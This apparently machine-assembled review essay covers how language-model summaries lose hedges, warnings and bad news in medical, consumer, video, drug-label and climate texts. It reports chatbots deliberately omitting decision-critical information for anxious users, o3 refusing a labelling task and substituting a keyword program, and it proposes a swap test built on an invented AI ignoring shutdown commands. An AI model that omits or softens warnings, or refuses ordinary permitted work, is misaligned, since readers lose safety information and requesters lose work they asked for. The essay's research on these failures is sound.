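Clinical notes contain hedges that doctors chose carefully. Speech also contains many casual hedges, and losing those may not change how certain a claim is. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a small model, Qwen2, summarize the transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese equivalents of "kind of" and "I wonder", were much rarer in the summaries. Formal hedges, such as "probably" and "it is considered that", were slightly more common, but the total still fell.

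Hedges were less frequent in the summaries than in the videos, but so were words that express certainty. Wake and colleagues conclude that the summaries read more like polished explanations, rather than simply becoming more assertive. The summaries used fewer emotional and personal expressions and more technical and institutional terms.

This change in style may have made misleading videos seem more trustworthy. Wake and colleagues had a second model classify each video as real or fake, counting a video as fake if it contained false or misleading information that could harm someone who believed it. The model mistook 1 of the 64 fake videos for real when given the full transcript, and 32 when given the summary. With summaries, it also recognized 8 of the 10 real videos instead of 4, but it called more than half of all the videos real.

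Lost hedges cannot be the whole explanation. In another version of the test, a model selected medical sentences from the transcript without rewriting them. Hedges remained about as common, yet the classifier still mistook 9 fake videos for real ones. The sample was small and one researcher assigned all the labels, but the result shows that a summary can make a dubious source look better without stating any individual claim more firmly.

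Hospitals face a related problem when they use software that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of such drafts with the versions clinicians approved. In the passages they reworded, clinicians added hedges in 4,803 sections that had none and removed all the hedges from 3,135. When they replaced one hedge with another, the most common change was from "likely" to "possibly".

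The counts overstate the evidence that clinicians were correcting drafts that sounded too certain, because the clinicians' replacements were also longer than the text they replaced. Both versions had roughly 3 hedges per 100 words. The list of hedges also includes "or" and "if", which often express no doubt. The change from "likely" to "possibly" is more convincing evidence, because it weakens a claim without adding text. However, Zhou and colleagues did not compare the drafts with the conversations, so a hedge missing from a draft may be one the doctor never said aloud.

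### Do lost hedges change what clinicians do?

Du and colleagues left this question for future work. The closest direct evidence comes from a ten-week trial at a Stanford hospital unit, where a system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries of patients' stays for 11 physicians. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries and found omissions in 25, some of which did not fully convey diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses. The researchers concluded that the omissions "did not alter immediate management decisions", and physicians rated 88 of the 100 summaries as having no potential for harm.

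This is reassuring about the physicians who reviewed the drafts, but they were treating the patients and could remember doubts that the drafts left out. A family doctor who receives the summary after the patient goes home may have no other account of the stay, and the trial did not test what a doctor in that position would do.

Physicians may also miss errors when they review AI drafts. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, which covered 100 hospital admissions, physicians changed 31.5% of the text in AI-written summaries and 44.8% in those written by physicians. The researchers took the lower figure as a sign that the AI summaries were of higher quality. But Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, which raised the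 concern that reviewers trust polished text too readily. A lost hedge would be especially easy to miss, because the condition itself does appear in the record.

Research without AI gives some idea of how a firmer diagnosis might affect doctors' decisions. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) examined about 108,000 emergency visits by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Sometimes the triage note, which a nurse writes before the doctor sees the patient, mentioned heart failure as well as the symptom. After adjusting for other differences, Ly and colleagues found that doctors tested 8.8% of these patients for pulmonary embolism, compared with 13.4% of the others. The tests they did order came about 15 minutes later. The share of patients found to have an embolism within 30 days was about the same in both groups.

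Nurses did not assign these labels at random, so something else about the patients may explain part of the difference. If the label did influence the doctors, a summary that turns "possible heart failure" into "heart failure" could lead them to worry more about one disease and give less attention to another.

A randomized experiment found a smaller effect. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) gave medical interns six fictional referral letters, some of which suggested a diagnosis. The interns listed an average of 1.85 possible diagnoses when the letter suggested none, 1.52 when it suggested the right one and 1.42 when it suggested a wrong one. Their accuracy and confidence did not change detectably, but the main analysis included only 39 interns and could have missed a modest effect. The experiment also compared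 a suggested diagnosis with none, so it did not test the effect of losing a hedge. To test that, researchers would need to give clinicians notes that differ only in whether they contain "possible pneumonia" or "pneumonia", and record which tests and treatments they order.

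## Tone and omitted bad news in everyday summaries

Product reviews and news interviews rarely contain a formal warning, but they often contain bad news, such as a battery that dies within a day or an official who cannot explain where the money went. A summary can soften this news by changing its tone or leaving it out. Studies disagree about whether models soften or sharpen the tone. The most striking omission was in a test with a video of a car hitting a pedestrian, where 19 of 20 summaries did not mention the collision.

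### Reviews and interviews

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had six language models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then labeled every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases on average, ranging from 14.5% for Llama 3 8B on reviews to 45.9% for Qwen3 4B on interviews.

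That average combines changes in opposite directions. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks the changes down for four of the models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini. The table gives the averages for these four as percentages of all summaries.

| Change of label | Interviews | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
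| **More positive** | **13.6%** | **8.2%** |
| Negative to neutral | 10.8% | 4.3% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Negative to positive | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| **More negative** | **10.2%** | **11.8%** |
| Neutral to negative | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| Positive to neutral | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Positive to negative | 0.1% | 0.8% |

In the interviews, shifts from negative to neutral slightly outnumbered shifts from neutral to negative. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, and Alessa and colleagues infer that models tend to downplay praise. But much of that result comes from Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, which turned 21.2% of all reviews from positive to neutral. The other three models did so for 6 to 7%, and their shifts in the two directions nearly cancel out.

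The reviews show flattening more clearly. Almost three quarters of the changes were from favorable or unfavorable to neutral. The interviews show less flattening, because many that began as neutral became negative.

The share of negative reviews that the models made milder also depends on how many reviews were negative. If 70% of the reviews were positive and 20% were negative, the models would have made about 16% of the positive reviews less positive and about 30% of the negative ones less negative. Complaints would then be more likely than praise to be toned down, even though the table shows more changes toward the negative.

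### How much of the change is real?

Some of the changed labels are probably mistakes by the labeler. Alessa and colleagues report in their replies to peer reviewers that they asked GPT-4o-mini to infer star ratings from 500 Amazon reviews, and it placed 92% of them in the correct band out of three. If a labeler with that accuracy made independent errors on a review and its summary, the two labels would disagree about 15% of the time even when the tone had not changed. For three of the models, the label changed on 14.5 to 16% of reviews.

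The errors are probably not fully independent, because a review that is hard to classify tends to produce a summary that is hard to classify in the same way, so the true share of noise should be lower. Noise also does not easily explain the rates of 27 to 35% for Phi-3 Mini, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on the same reviews. Still, small differences between directions, such as the one in the interviews, deserve little confidence.

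The main example in the earlier version of the paper shows another difficulty, which is that the label for the original review may be less accurate than the label for its summary. A customer praises a Samsung tablet for its price, apps and looks, then complains about storage, connection problems and the battery, and finally returns it, "disappointed". GPT-4o-mini labeled this review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. The summary omits some of the praise, but it mentions the apps and the customization, lists the main complaints and reports the return. Someone deciding whether to buy the tablet would get a fair account from it.

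Alessa and colleagues did not compare the models with human summarizers, and one peer reviewer objected. The researchers replied that companies use models at a scale where human summaries are not feasible, so the relevant question is whether the models' changes are acceptable. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to use a model, but without a human comparison, the 26% figure does not show whether models change tone more than people do when shortening a long, mixed review.

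### What readers did with the rosier summaries

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether a change of tone affects decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, they recruited 70 people to read reviews of products such as headsets and radios, either in the original or as summarized by a model. Participants said they would buy the product in about 84% of cases after reading the summary and 52% after reading the original. The paper describes this as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 60% more likely.

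The researchers chose examples with extreme changes, so this result does not estimate the effect of an average summary. Every summary in the experiment had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, but only 3.9% of review summaries from the four models in the table did that. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points and the other summaries had no effect, purchases would rise by a little over 1 point overall. The more common shift from positive to neutral could cancel that increase.

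The experiment shows that readers follow a summary that reverses a review's verdict. The price they were willing to pay rose by 4.5%, much less than their willingness to buy.

Readers who believe they have discounted a summary may still have absorbed its tone. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of online shopping, found that participants ranked AI summaries below user reviews in influence and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants' rankings indicated.

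### Hotel summaries that sound better than the reviews

Quan and Shen (2026) found a much more consistent lean toward good news in TripAdvisor's AI summaries of hotel reviews. In *Soft Deception by Design*, which they presented at the US Federal Trade Commission, they compared the summaries for 905 hotels with 96,630 customer reviews, using VADER, a program that rates the sentiment of a text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. Quan and Shen argue that customers most need accurate information about these hotels.

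However, the scoring could produce a gap like this even if the summaries were fair. VADER gives each emotional word a positive or negative value, adds the values to get a total x, and converts the total to a score:

score = x / √(x² + 15).

The score approaches 1 quickly as positive words accumulate. In an invented example, 85 of a hotel's 100 reviews score 0.95 and the other 15 score −0.65, so the average is 0.71. A summary that keeps roughly the same balance might contain ten positive words and two negative ones. If each positive word adds 2 points and each negative word subtracts 2, the total is 16 and the summary scores 0.97.

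The same arithmetic can produce a larger gap for a worse hotel. If 60 of 100 reviews score 0.9 and 40 score −0.6, the average is 0.30. A summary with six positive words and four negative ones would score 0.72. The gap of 0.42 is close to the maximum of about 0.45 that Quan and Shen report for low-quality hotels. At five stars the gap shrinks toward zero, as expected when the reviews score near the maximum.

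These examples show that comparing the average score of many short reviews with a single score for the summary is a poor test of fairness, but TripAdvisor's summaries may still be unfair. A better test would count how many of the common complaints appear in the summary and assess how prominent they are. The study also covers only one platform, so its results could reflect either the model's habits or the instructions the company gave it. A travel site has an obvious reason to prefer summaries that make people want to book.

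### More emotional words in both directions

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues studied editing rather than summarizing. They asked GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using comments from a human expert. They counted words that a standard dictionary of emotions lists as positive or negative. In general revisions, the models increased the density of positive words by 37 to 54% and of negative words by 24 to 38%. When the students revised their own essays, the density of emotional words typically changed by less than 5%.

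Part of this increase may come from a denser style. The models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and added many adjectives and nouns. Pronouns have no emotional value in such a dictionary, but adjectives often do, so replacing pronouns with adjectives raises both the positive and the negative count without necessarily making the argument more emotional.

A summary with more negative words can still omit bad news. One student gave four arguments against self-driving cars, including that the cars do not eliminate accidents, but concluded that the benefits were greater. GPT-5-mini's summary described the benefits in detail and reduced the objections to a remark that the technology "is imperfect" and needs regulation. It did keep the student's mention of a fatal collision in Arizona.

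Another edit that was supposed to correct only grammar changed the student's argument. The student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America "is not ready". Reversing the comparison made the cars look better, while removing "perhaps" made them look worse. Counting emotional words would not detect either change.

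In a separate experiment with 100 people, essays by those who relied heavily on a model were 69% more likely to be neutral on whether money leads to happiness. Together with the edited essays, this suggests that writing can use stronger emotional language and still express a less definite position.

### Why the studies disagree

The three studies measured different things, so their results may all be correct.

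| Study | Task | Models | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alessa and colleagues | Summarize one review or interview | Six, mostly small | One label for the whole text | Changes in both directions |
| Quan and Shen | Summarize many reviews of a hotel | TripAdvisor's system | Sum of word values | More positive |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Revise an essay | Three commercial models | Density of emotional words | More positive and more negative words |

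The task probably matters most. A summary of one angry review has only that review to report, while a summary of 100 hotel reviews can leave out the angriest guests and still represent the majority. An editor need not leave anything out and may add emphasis to make an argument more persuasive. The models differ too, and Alessa and colleagues' results vary so much between models that a tendency in one is weak evidence about another.

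The measures could also disagree about the same text. If a summary replaces "I am disappointed" with "storage is insufficient and unreliable", a word count may show just as much negative language, even though a reader notices that the personal frustration is gone. Researchers could score the same summaries in all three ways to find out how much of the disagreement comes from measurement.

*What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) had models rewrite about 2,000 crime news articles, both as summaries that had to stay close to the source and as stories told from an assigned narrator's point of view. One kind of distortion, which affected how responsibility was portrayed, was rare in the summaries and up to seven times as common in the stories. Where its direction was clear, it made the perpetrator seem less responsible two-thirds of the time. The instruction to stay close to the source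 seems to have prevented much of this distortion, so results from stories or edited essays may overstate what happens in ordinary summaries.

None of these measures tracks danger directly. A review might praise a heater for five paragraphs and mention once that its cord melted. A summary that omits the melted cord, the review's only warning of a fire risk, would still be labeled positive and could score slightly higher on VADER.

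### The crash that the summaries left out

Sometimes a summary omits the central event. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) asked AI systems to summarize short videos of a car hitting a pedestrian, then tested how misleading summaries affect the memory of people who had watched the event.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a 25-second animated clip in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. Researchers asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries of this clip and a nearly identical one. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Someone who had not seen the video would not learn of the danger from those 19 summaries.

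The 95% rate applies to essentially one event, so it does not estimate how often video summaries omit an accident. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) used 120 different clips, and 36% of the summaries missed at least one legally relevant occurrence. That rate is high for evidence in a legal case, but far below 95%. Only 55% of the summaries were free of factual errors.

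The memory experiment had 331 participants, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (商傳媒, 2026). They watched the car hit the pedestrian and read a summary 24 to 48 hours later. Those who read an accurate summary then got the key detail right 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read a misleading one. The effect was about as strong when participants knew an AI had written the summary, and it did not depend on how much they trusted AI.

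This large effect weakens the assumption that an eyewitness will catch a summary's mistakes. But the misleading summaries got a detail of the scene wrong, so the result does not show that people who saw the collision would forget it after reading a summary that left it out. A false statement gives readers something to remember in place of what they saw, whereas they may notice an omission. The delay of a day or two may also have made the memories easier to change than they would be right after the event.

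### Failing to see an event and choosing not to mention it

A video summary can omit a collision because the model never detected it, or because the model detected it and left it out. Only the second is a failure of summarizing. An instruction to keep bad news cannot help if the model never detected the collision.

A video model may plausibly omit an event from its summary because it failed to detect it. Many video systems examine only a sample of the frames, so they can miss a collision that lasts less than a second. Cao, Song and colleagues found in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* that leading models rarely mentioned harmful material that human viewers could plainly see, even when it filled the screen. They attribute this partly to the models sampling too few moments of the video.

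*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives another example. CrashChat, a video model, was asked for a detailed description of a scene in which a motorbike was riding straight toward the camera car on the wrong side of the road. It described "a busy street with various vehicles and people" and left out the motorbike. Since the question asked for detail, a preference for brevity is unlikely to explain the omission.

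A system that misperceives its input can also produce an absurd summary. The OECD's *TikTok Scales Back AI Video Summaries After Generating Bizarre Errors* (2026) reports that TikTok cut back its AI video summaries after one described the performer Charli D'Amelio as a "collection of blueberries". Readers are unlikely to mistake this for a choice about tone. When a similar kind of system omits a crash from a summary, the error is much harder to spot because the summary seems calm and sensible.

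The count of 19 omissions doesn't show which explanation applies to the crash video. Researchers could test this by asking the same model afterward whether the car touched the pedestrian. Since a leading question might itself prompt a "yes", they would also need a matching clip in which the car stops in time. A model that answers correctly for both clips has the information but left it out of its summary. Researchers could also ask the model to summarize a written account of the same 25 seconds. If that summary mentions the collision and the video summary doesn't, the model probably failed to perceive the collision in the video.

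Text-only systems provide better evidence of deliberate selection. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested chatbots that store notes about their users. When the notes described an anxious user who liked short answers, and the user asked the chatbot to keep things simple, between 23% and 68% of answers left out information critical to the user's decision, depending on the model. Some of the models' written reasoning included an explicit decision to omit information because of the user. When the models first listed what any user must know, without seeing the notes, much of the missing information returned, so they had been able to supply it. The study tested answers to questions, not summaries, but a request to summarize a worrying document for an anxious reader could lead to the same kind of omission.

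## Warnings about medicines, climate change and AI

A drug label tells some patients not to take the drug, and a climate report uses fixed terms to show how sure experts are of many of its findings. There is good evidence that models often leave out drug risks when they answer from memory, but less evidence about what they omit when they summarize the label itself. On climate change, models are poor at guessing the experts' confidence when the confidence term is removed, and they make emotional posts more neutral when rephrasing them. None of these experiments used warnings about AI, but a fairly simple test could show whether models treat such warnings differently.

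### Drug risks missing from answers

In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT in delivering patient instructions for medications*, experts assessed several versions of ChatGPT's instructions for the diabetes drug tirzepatide, the antidepressant citalopram and the blood thinner apixaban, and judged nearly all of them incomplete. One version for tirzepatide omitted all adverse effects, including thyroid cancer and pancreatitis. ChatGPT apparently wrote these instructions without a leaflet to work from, so the omissions don't show what it would cut when summarizing a source.

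*Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) catalogs similar errors but doesn't show how often they happen. In one conversation, a model discussed starting an antidepressant with a first-time user but omitted the boxed warning about suicidal thoughts. A boxed warning is the most prominent kind that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts on a label. In another conversation, a model recommended the antidepressant sertraline without discussing alcohol.

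The best source for a rate is *Communication of uncertainties about recent cancer drugs in large language models*, by Cherla, Naci and colleagues (2025). It covers the ten cancer drugs approved between 2019 and 2022 on which Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people, spent the most in 2022. FDA reviewers had recorded 38 uncertainties about the trials behind these drugs. For example, some trials had no comparison group, and for nine of the ten drugs the reviewers doubted how far the results would apply to other patients. Cherla and colleagues asked four models how well each drug worked, and then whether there was any uncertainty about this.

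| Model | "How well does it work?" | "Is there anything uncertain?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 of 38 | 8 of 38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 of 38 | 5 of 38 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 of 38 | 5 of 38 |

The low scores in the first column are partly excusable, since a short answer to a general question can't cover every weakness of a trial. Those in the second column are harder to excuse, because asking directly doubled the number of uncertainties the models mentioned, but they still missed about five out of six. These models are now old, and a current model that searches the FDA's documents before answering might do much better.

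Most of the models also gave similar, non-specific uncertainties for every drug, so a patient can read many hedges and still learn nothing specific about the drug they asked about.

### Why models might know benefits better than risks

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) propose in *LABEL* that the problem begins with what people write about drugs. They compared indications, the conditions a drug treats, with contraindications, the conditions in which a patient must not take it. For example, the antibiotic ciprofloxacin is contraindicated for people with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, because the drug can worsen the weakness.

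One study drew three indications and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs from a medical database and checked whether the drug's Wikipedia article named them. The articles named 20% of the indications and 10% of the contraindications. In abstracts of medical research, the figures were 26% and 11%, although half of the searches specifically looked for harms. FDA labels covered both about equally.

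This means that any particular contraindication is less likely to appear in an article than any particular indication. It doesn't necessarily mean that the articles contain fewer warnings in total, because the database lists about three times as many contraindications as indications per drug. The matching was also strict: an article that warned about "liver disease" wasn't counted as mentioning a contraindication in cirrhosis, and writers may describe risks more broadly than uses. But Rayeed and colleagues applied the same rule to the FDA labels and found no gap there, so strictness alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

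Rayeed and colleagues then gave multiple-choice questions to five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 18.3 points on indications but only 5 points on contraindications, where it stayed close to guessing. When the researchers supplied a passage that stated the answer, the models did as well on contraindications as on indications.

That last result matters most for summaries, because someone who asks for a summary supplies the text. If a model summarizes an FDA label and leaves out a contraindication, it more likely failed to select the fact than lacked the knowledge, since models of this kind can find such facts in a passage when asked. If the source is a Wikipedia article, though, the contraindication may never have been there, and even a faithful summary would leave the patient uninformed.

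Models sometimes overstate drug risks. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 83 studies of models in drug safety. In studies of drug interactions, the models often caught the real dangers but also raised many false alarms. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude frequently reported interactions that weren't on the reference list. So a model may report too many risks when asked to look for them, but too few when asked how to take a drug or how well it works. A request for a summary seems closer to the second case because it doesn't tell the model to look for risks.

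### When the model has the text

Only five of the 83 studies in the review dealt with drug labels, medication guides and similar regulatory documents, and several of those were about extracting facts rather than summarizing. In the most relevant one, Ying and colleagues had ChatGPT summarize drug-labeling documents. Kim and colleagues write that the summaries were readable and informative but needed careful quality control to avoid omitting safety-critical content. They don't give the number of omitted warnings or say which ones were at risk, so their account is a reason to check such summaries but doesn't show how often they fail.

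*Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines* tested GPT-4 on revising clinical guidelines to make them easier to read. The improvement was small, and the revision made unintended changes to a minority of the information, mostly by omitting it. This fits the pattern in clinical notes, where models dropped conditions more often than they made them definite. However, the result covers all kinds of information, and losing a sentence of background matters much less than losing a maximum dose.

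Giving a model the patient leaflet does not clearly solve the problem either. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, 62 health professionals rated instructions without knowing which system had written them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had a median score of 66.5 on its own and 79.9 with access to leaflets, but the scores varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. ChatGPT scored 88.4 without the leaflets. The scores combined clarity, completeness, usefulness and errors, so clear writing could have made up for a missing warning.

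A better study would list every warning in a set of labels, rank the warnings by severity and check whether each one appears in the summary. It would also need to record how strong the summary's instructions to the patient are. For example, a summary might change "Do not take this drug if you have kidney disease" to "Tell your doctor if you have kidney disease", which adds no hedge or false claim but no longer tells the patient not to take the drug. Or it might say "Talk to your doctor before starting any medicine", which omits the warning about kidney disease.

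That last sentence is a disclaimer, which a model can add to any answer without using the label. It may be good advice, but a patient with kidney disease learns nothing about this drug from it. A study of whether summaries keep warnings should therefore not count it as a kept warning.

### The climate panel's two scales

Most writers choose their hedges informally, which makes it hard to say exactly what a summary has lost. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses fixed terms for its hedges, taken from the 2010 *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues.

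The IPCC's *Technical Summary* uses two measures. Confidence describes how good the evidence is and how well the experts agree, on five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. Likelihood gives the probability of an outcome.

| Term | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
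| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

"Likely" therefore means a chance of at least about two in three. Canada in Changing Climate's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report* uses the same scales and describes the boundaries between categories as fuzzy.

*Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021), from the US think tank R Street Institute, gives sea level rise over the 21st century as an example of something virtually certain. A summary that says sea level will rise this century loses almost nothing, because the experts left at most a 1% chance that it wouldn't. A summary that says sea level "may" rise is much worse. The hedge could look careful to someone who hadn't read the report, but it softens the warning by reducing a near certainty to a possibility.

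Deleting the confidence label distorts a weak finding far more than a strong one. Without its label, the invented finding "Rainfall in the region will decline by 2050 (low confidence)" reads as firmly as the finding about sea level. If a summarizer removes every label, readers can no longer tell the strongest findings from the weakest. The R Street Institute argues that losing such distinctions also increases distrust, because people who think scientists claim certainty about everything may decide that the reports are political.

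Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. Good evidence can give experts high confidence that an event is very unlikely. A summary that keeps "likely" but drops "medium confidence" gives the odds but leaves out how strong the evidence for them is. *Confident, likely, or both* (Janzwood, 2020) notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the terms inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. A model's failure to guess a label is not always an error if the people who write the reports sometimes disagree about it.

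### Can a model recover a missing confidence level?

For *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment that ended with a confidence level in brackets. They removed the level from 300 of these sentences and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high. (Very low confidence hardly appears in the final reports.) Guessing would get 25% right. GPT-4 got 44% right, or 47% after seeing four examples. Three educated people without expertise in climate science averaged 36%.

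The models overestimated confidence in findings that the experts had rated low or medium. A bias toward certainty would produce this pattern, but so would poor guessing. If the four levels are scored from 0 to 3, random guesses average 1.5 for every group of sentences, which is too high for the low (0) and medium (1) groups and too low for the high (2) and very high (3) groups. The average error over all the sentences is more informative. When given examples, GPT-4 was too confident by only 0.08 of a level. Command-XL, a model from Cohere, was biased toward certainty, overestimating confidence by 0.68 of a level.

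In the follow-up, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), the best model without search was Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 48.7%. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, that is

(48.7 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) = 31.6%.

Progress between 2023 and 2025 was therefore slow. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on the other sentences did better, at 53.7%. Most of the models were overconfident on average, GPT-4o by 0.28 of a level.

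OpenAI's o3 refused to label all 300 sentences and, after repeated requests, wrote a short program to do it. The program assigned labels by keyword, choosing "high" for sentences with "very likely" and "low" for sentences with "unlikely", which confuses likelihood with confidence. It still got 40.7% right, which beat the three people and came within a few points of several models. Some of the models' apparent knowledge of climate evidence may therefore be little more than an association between words.

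The title of the follow-up refers to reasoning, the text that some models write before they answer. Lacombe and colleagues varied how many tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning Gemini 2.5 Flash could write.

| Reasoning allowed | Correct confidence levels |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Best short amount (64–192 tokens) | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens (maximum) | 41.7% |

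The paper concludes that longer reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration. The table doesn't show consistent impairment, because the model was as accurate with the longest reasoning as with none. With 300 sentences, each figure has a margin of error of more than 5 points, so the early gain could be chance. The evidence is better that some reasoning made the model more confident. Its average overconfidence rose from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% at 384 tokens, and it rose similarly on a second set of questions, about which substances cause cancer. But the experiment varied the reasoning of only one model.

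When Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web, its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. They attribute this to better access to evidence. A simpler explanation is that the reports are online, so the search often found the original sentence with its confidence level still in brackets. The model would then have been looking up the experts' answer rather than judging the evidence.

A summarizer should look up the confidence level, and it has the report to check. None of these results shows that models drop confidence levels from summaries. They do show that if a summary leaves out the level, neither an ordinary reader nor a model without search can reliably work out what it was. They also suggest that a model that replaced the experts' judgment with its own, as ChatGPT did in the headlines about climate change and vaccines, would often get the level wrong.

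Models may have memorized published reports, which complicates any test that uses them. In 2023, the models were about twice as good at telling confidence levels apart in the volume released before GPT-3.5's training data ended as in the two released later, although the volumes also cover different subjects. The IPCC (2026) opened a first draft of the physical science volume of its next assessment to expert review from August to October 2026. When the final version appears, researchers could run a cleaner test by immediately asking existing models to summarize its findings, because those models cannot have memorized the confidence levels.

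### Climate posts lose some of their emotion

People also warn about climate change in ordinary, emotional language. Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal had models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change and compared the emotional tone before and after. The new versions were consistently more neutral, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*. This held across models and prompts, even when the researchers told the models to preserve the original sentiment. They found a similar effect in Amazon reviews.

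Turner describes an earlier version of the research, which used GPT-4, in *How Gen AI Changes the Sentiment of What we Write*. Rephrasing moved both positive and negative tweets toward neutral, but it moved the negative ones further, so the tweets as a whole became slightly more positive. If the negative tweets were mostly warnings, rephrasing made them sound less urgent.

Some of the measured change may come from the scoring. The earlier version used VADER, the program that scored the hotel reviews, which gives extra weight to capital letters and exclamation marks. If a model rewrites "THIS IS TERRIFYING!!!" as "This is terrifying", the score drops even though the words are the same. This changes typing style more than meaning, but a reader would probably feel some of the difference too, so the lower score isn't purely an error.

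Random variation in the scores may also explain some of the apparent muting, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. A tweet with an extreme score is likely to get a milder one after rewording because part of the extremity was due to chance. But chance would also make other tweets' scores more extreme, leaving the overall spread about the same, and Turner quotes Eshghi as finding that the spread shrank.

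Whether it softens warnings is less clear, because a negative tweet about climate change isn't necessarily a warning. A tweet that angrily calls global warming a hoax will also get a negative score, and a model that calms it down weakens a denial of danger rather than a warning. The average over all 50,000 tweets can't show whether alarm about the climate loses more force than anger at climate scientists. That would require separating the tweets by what they claim.

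Other experiments gave mixed results. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) had models reply to climate posts from Twitter and Reddit or continue them. The output was more often neutral than the original posts, especially in replies, but the paper also discusses an increase in fear and anger in the models' text. When Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise student essays, the essays became more emotional, both positively and negatively, and the change was larger when no expert's comments guided the revision.

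Models may rewrite every text to be closer to their usual style, which would explain both results. A furious tweet has more emotional language than that style, so it would become calmer, while a student's essay has less, so it would become more emotional. In the same way, a dry safety notice might gain emotional words and a frightened eyewitness report might lose them. Researchers could test this by having one model rephrase the same warning written in several styles.

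All of these experiments involved rewriting, replying to or continuing text. Summarizing requires cutting text, which gives a model more chances to remove an emotional sentence. The model may also keep a dramatic sentence because it seems important.

### A swap test for warnings about AI

Warnings about AI are unusual because they concern the kind of product that is summarizing them, and sometimes the company that trained it. Training could make a model soften criticism of its maker, or it could make the model report that criticism more fully. The training data may also have biased the model toward a particular view of AI risk, and the model may adjust the warning to match. Results about drug labels and climate tweets can't show which of these effects occur.

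A swap test could show whether models soften or sharpen a warning depending on the technology or company it names. Researchers write a warning and change only that name. An invented warning might read: "In tests, the company's new control system ignored a shutdown command in 3 of 50 runs. Engineers cannot exclude a serious accident." The control system could be an AI agent, an industrial robot or the software of a chemical plant, and the company could be OpenAI, Google or a firm that doesn't exist. Each model summarizes every version.

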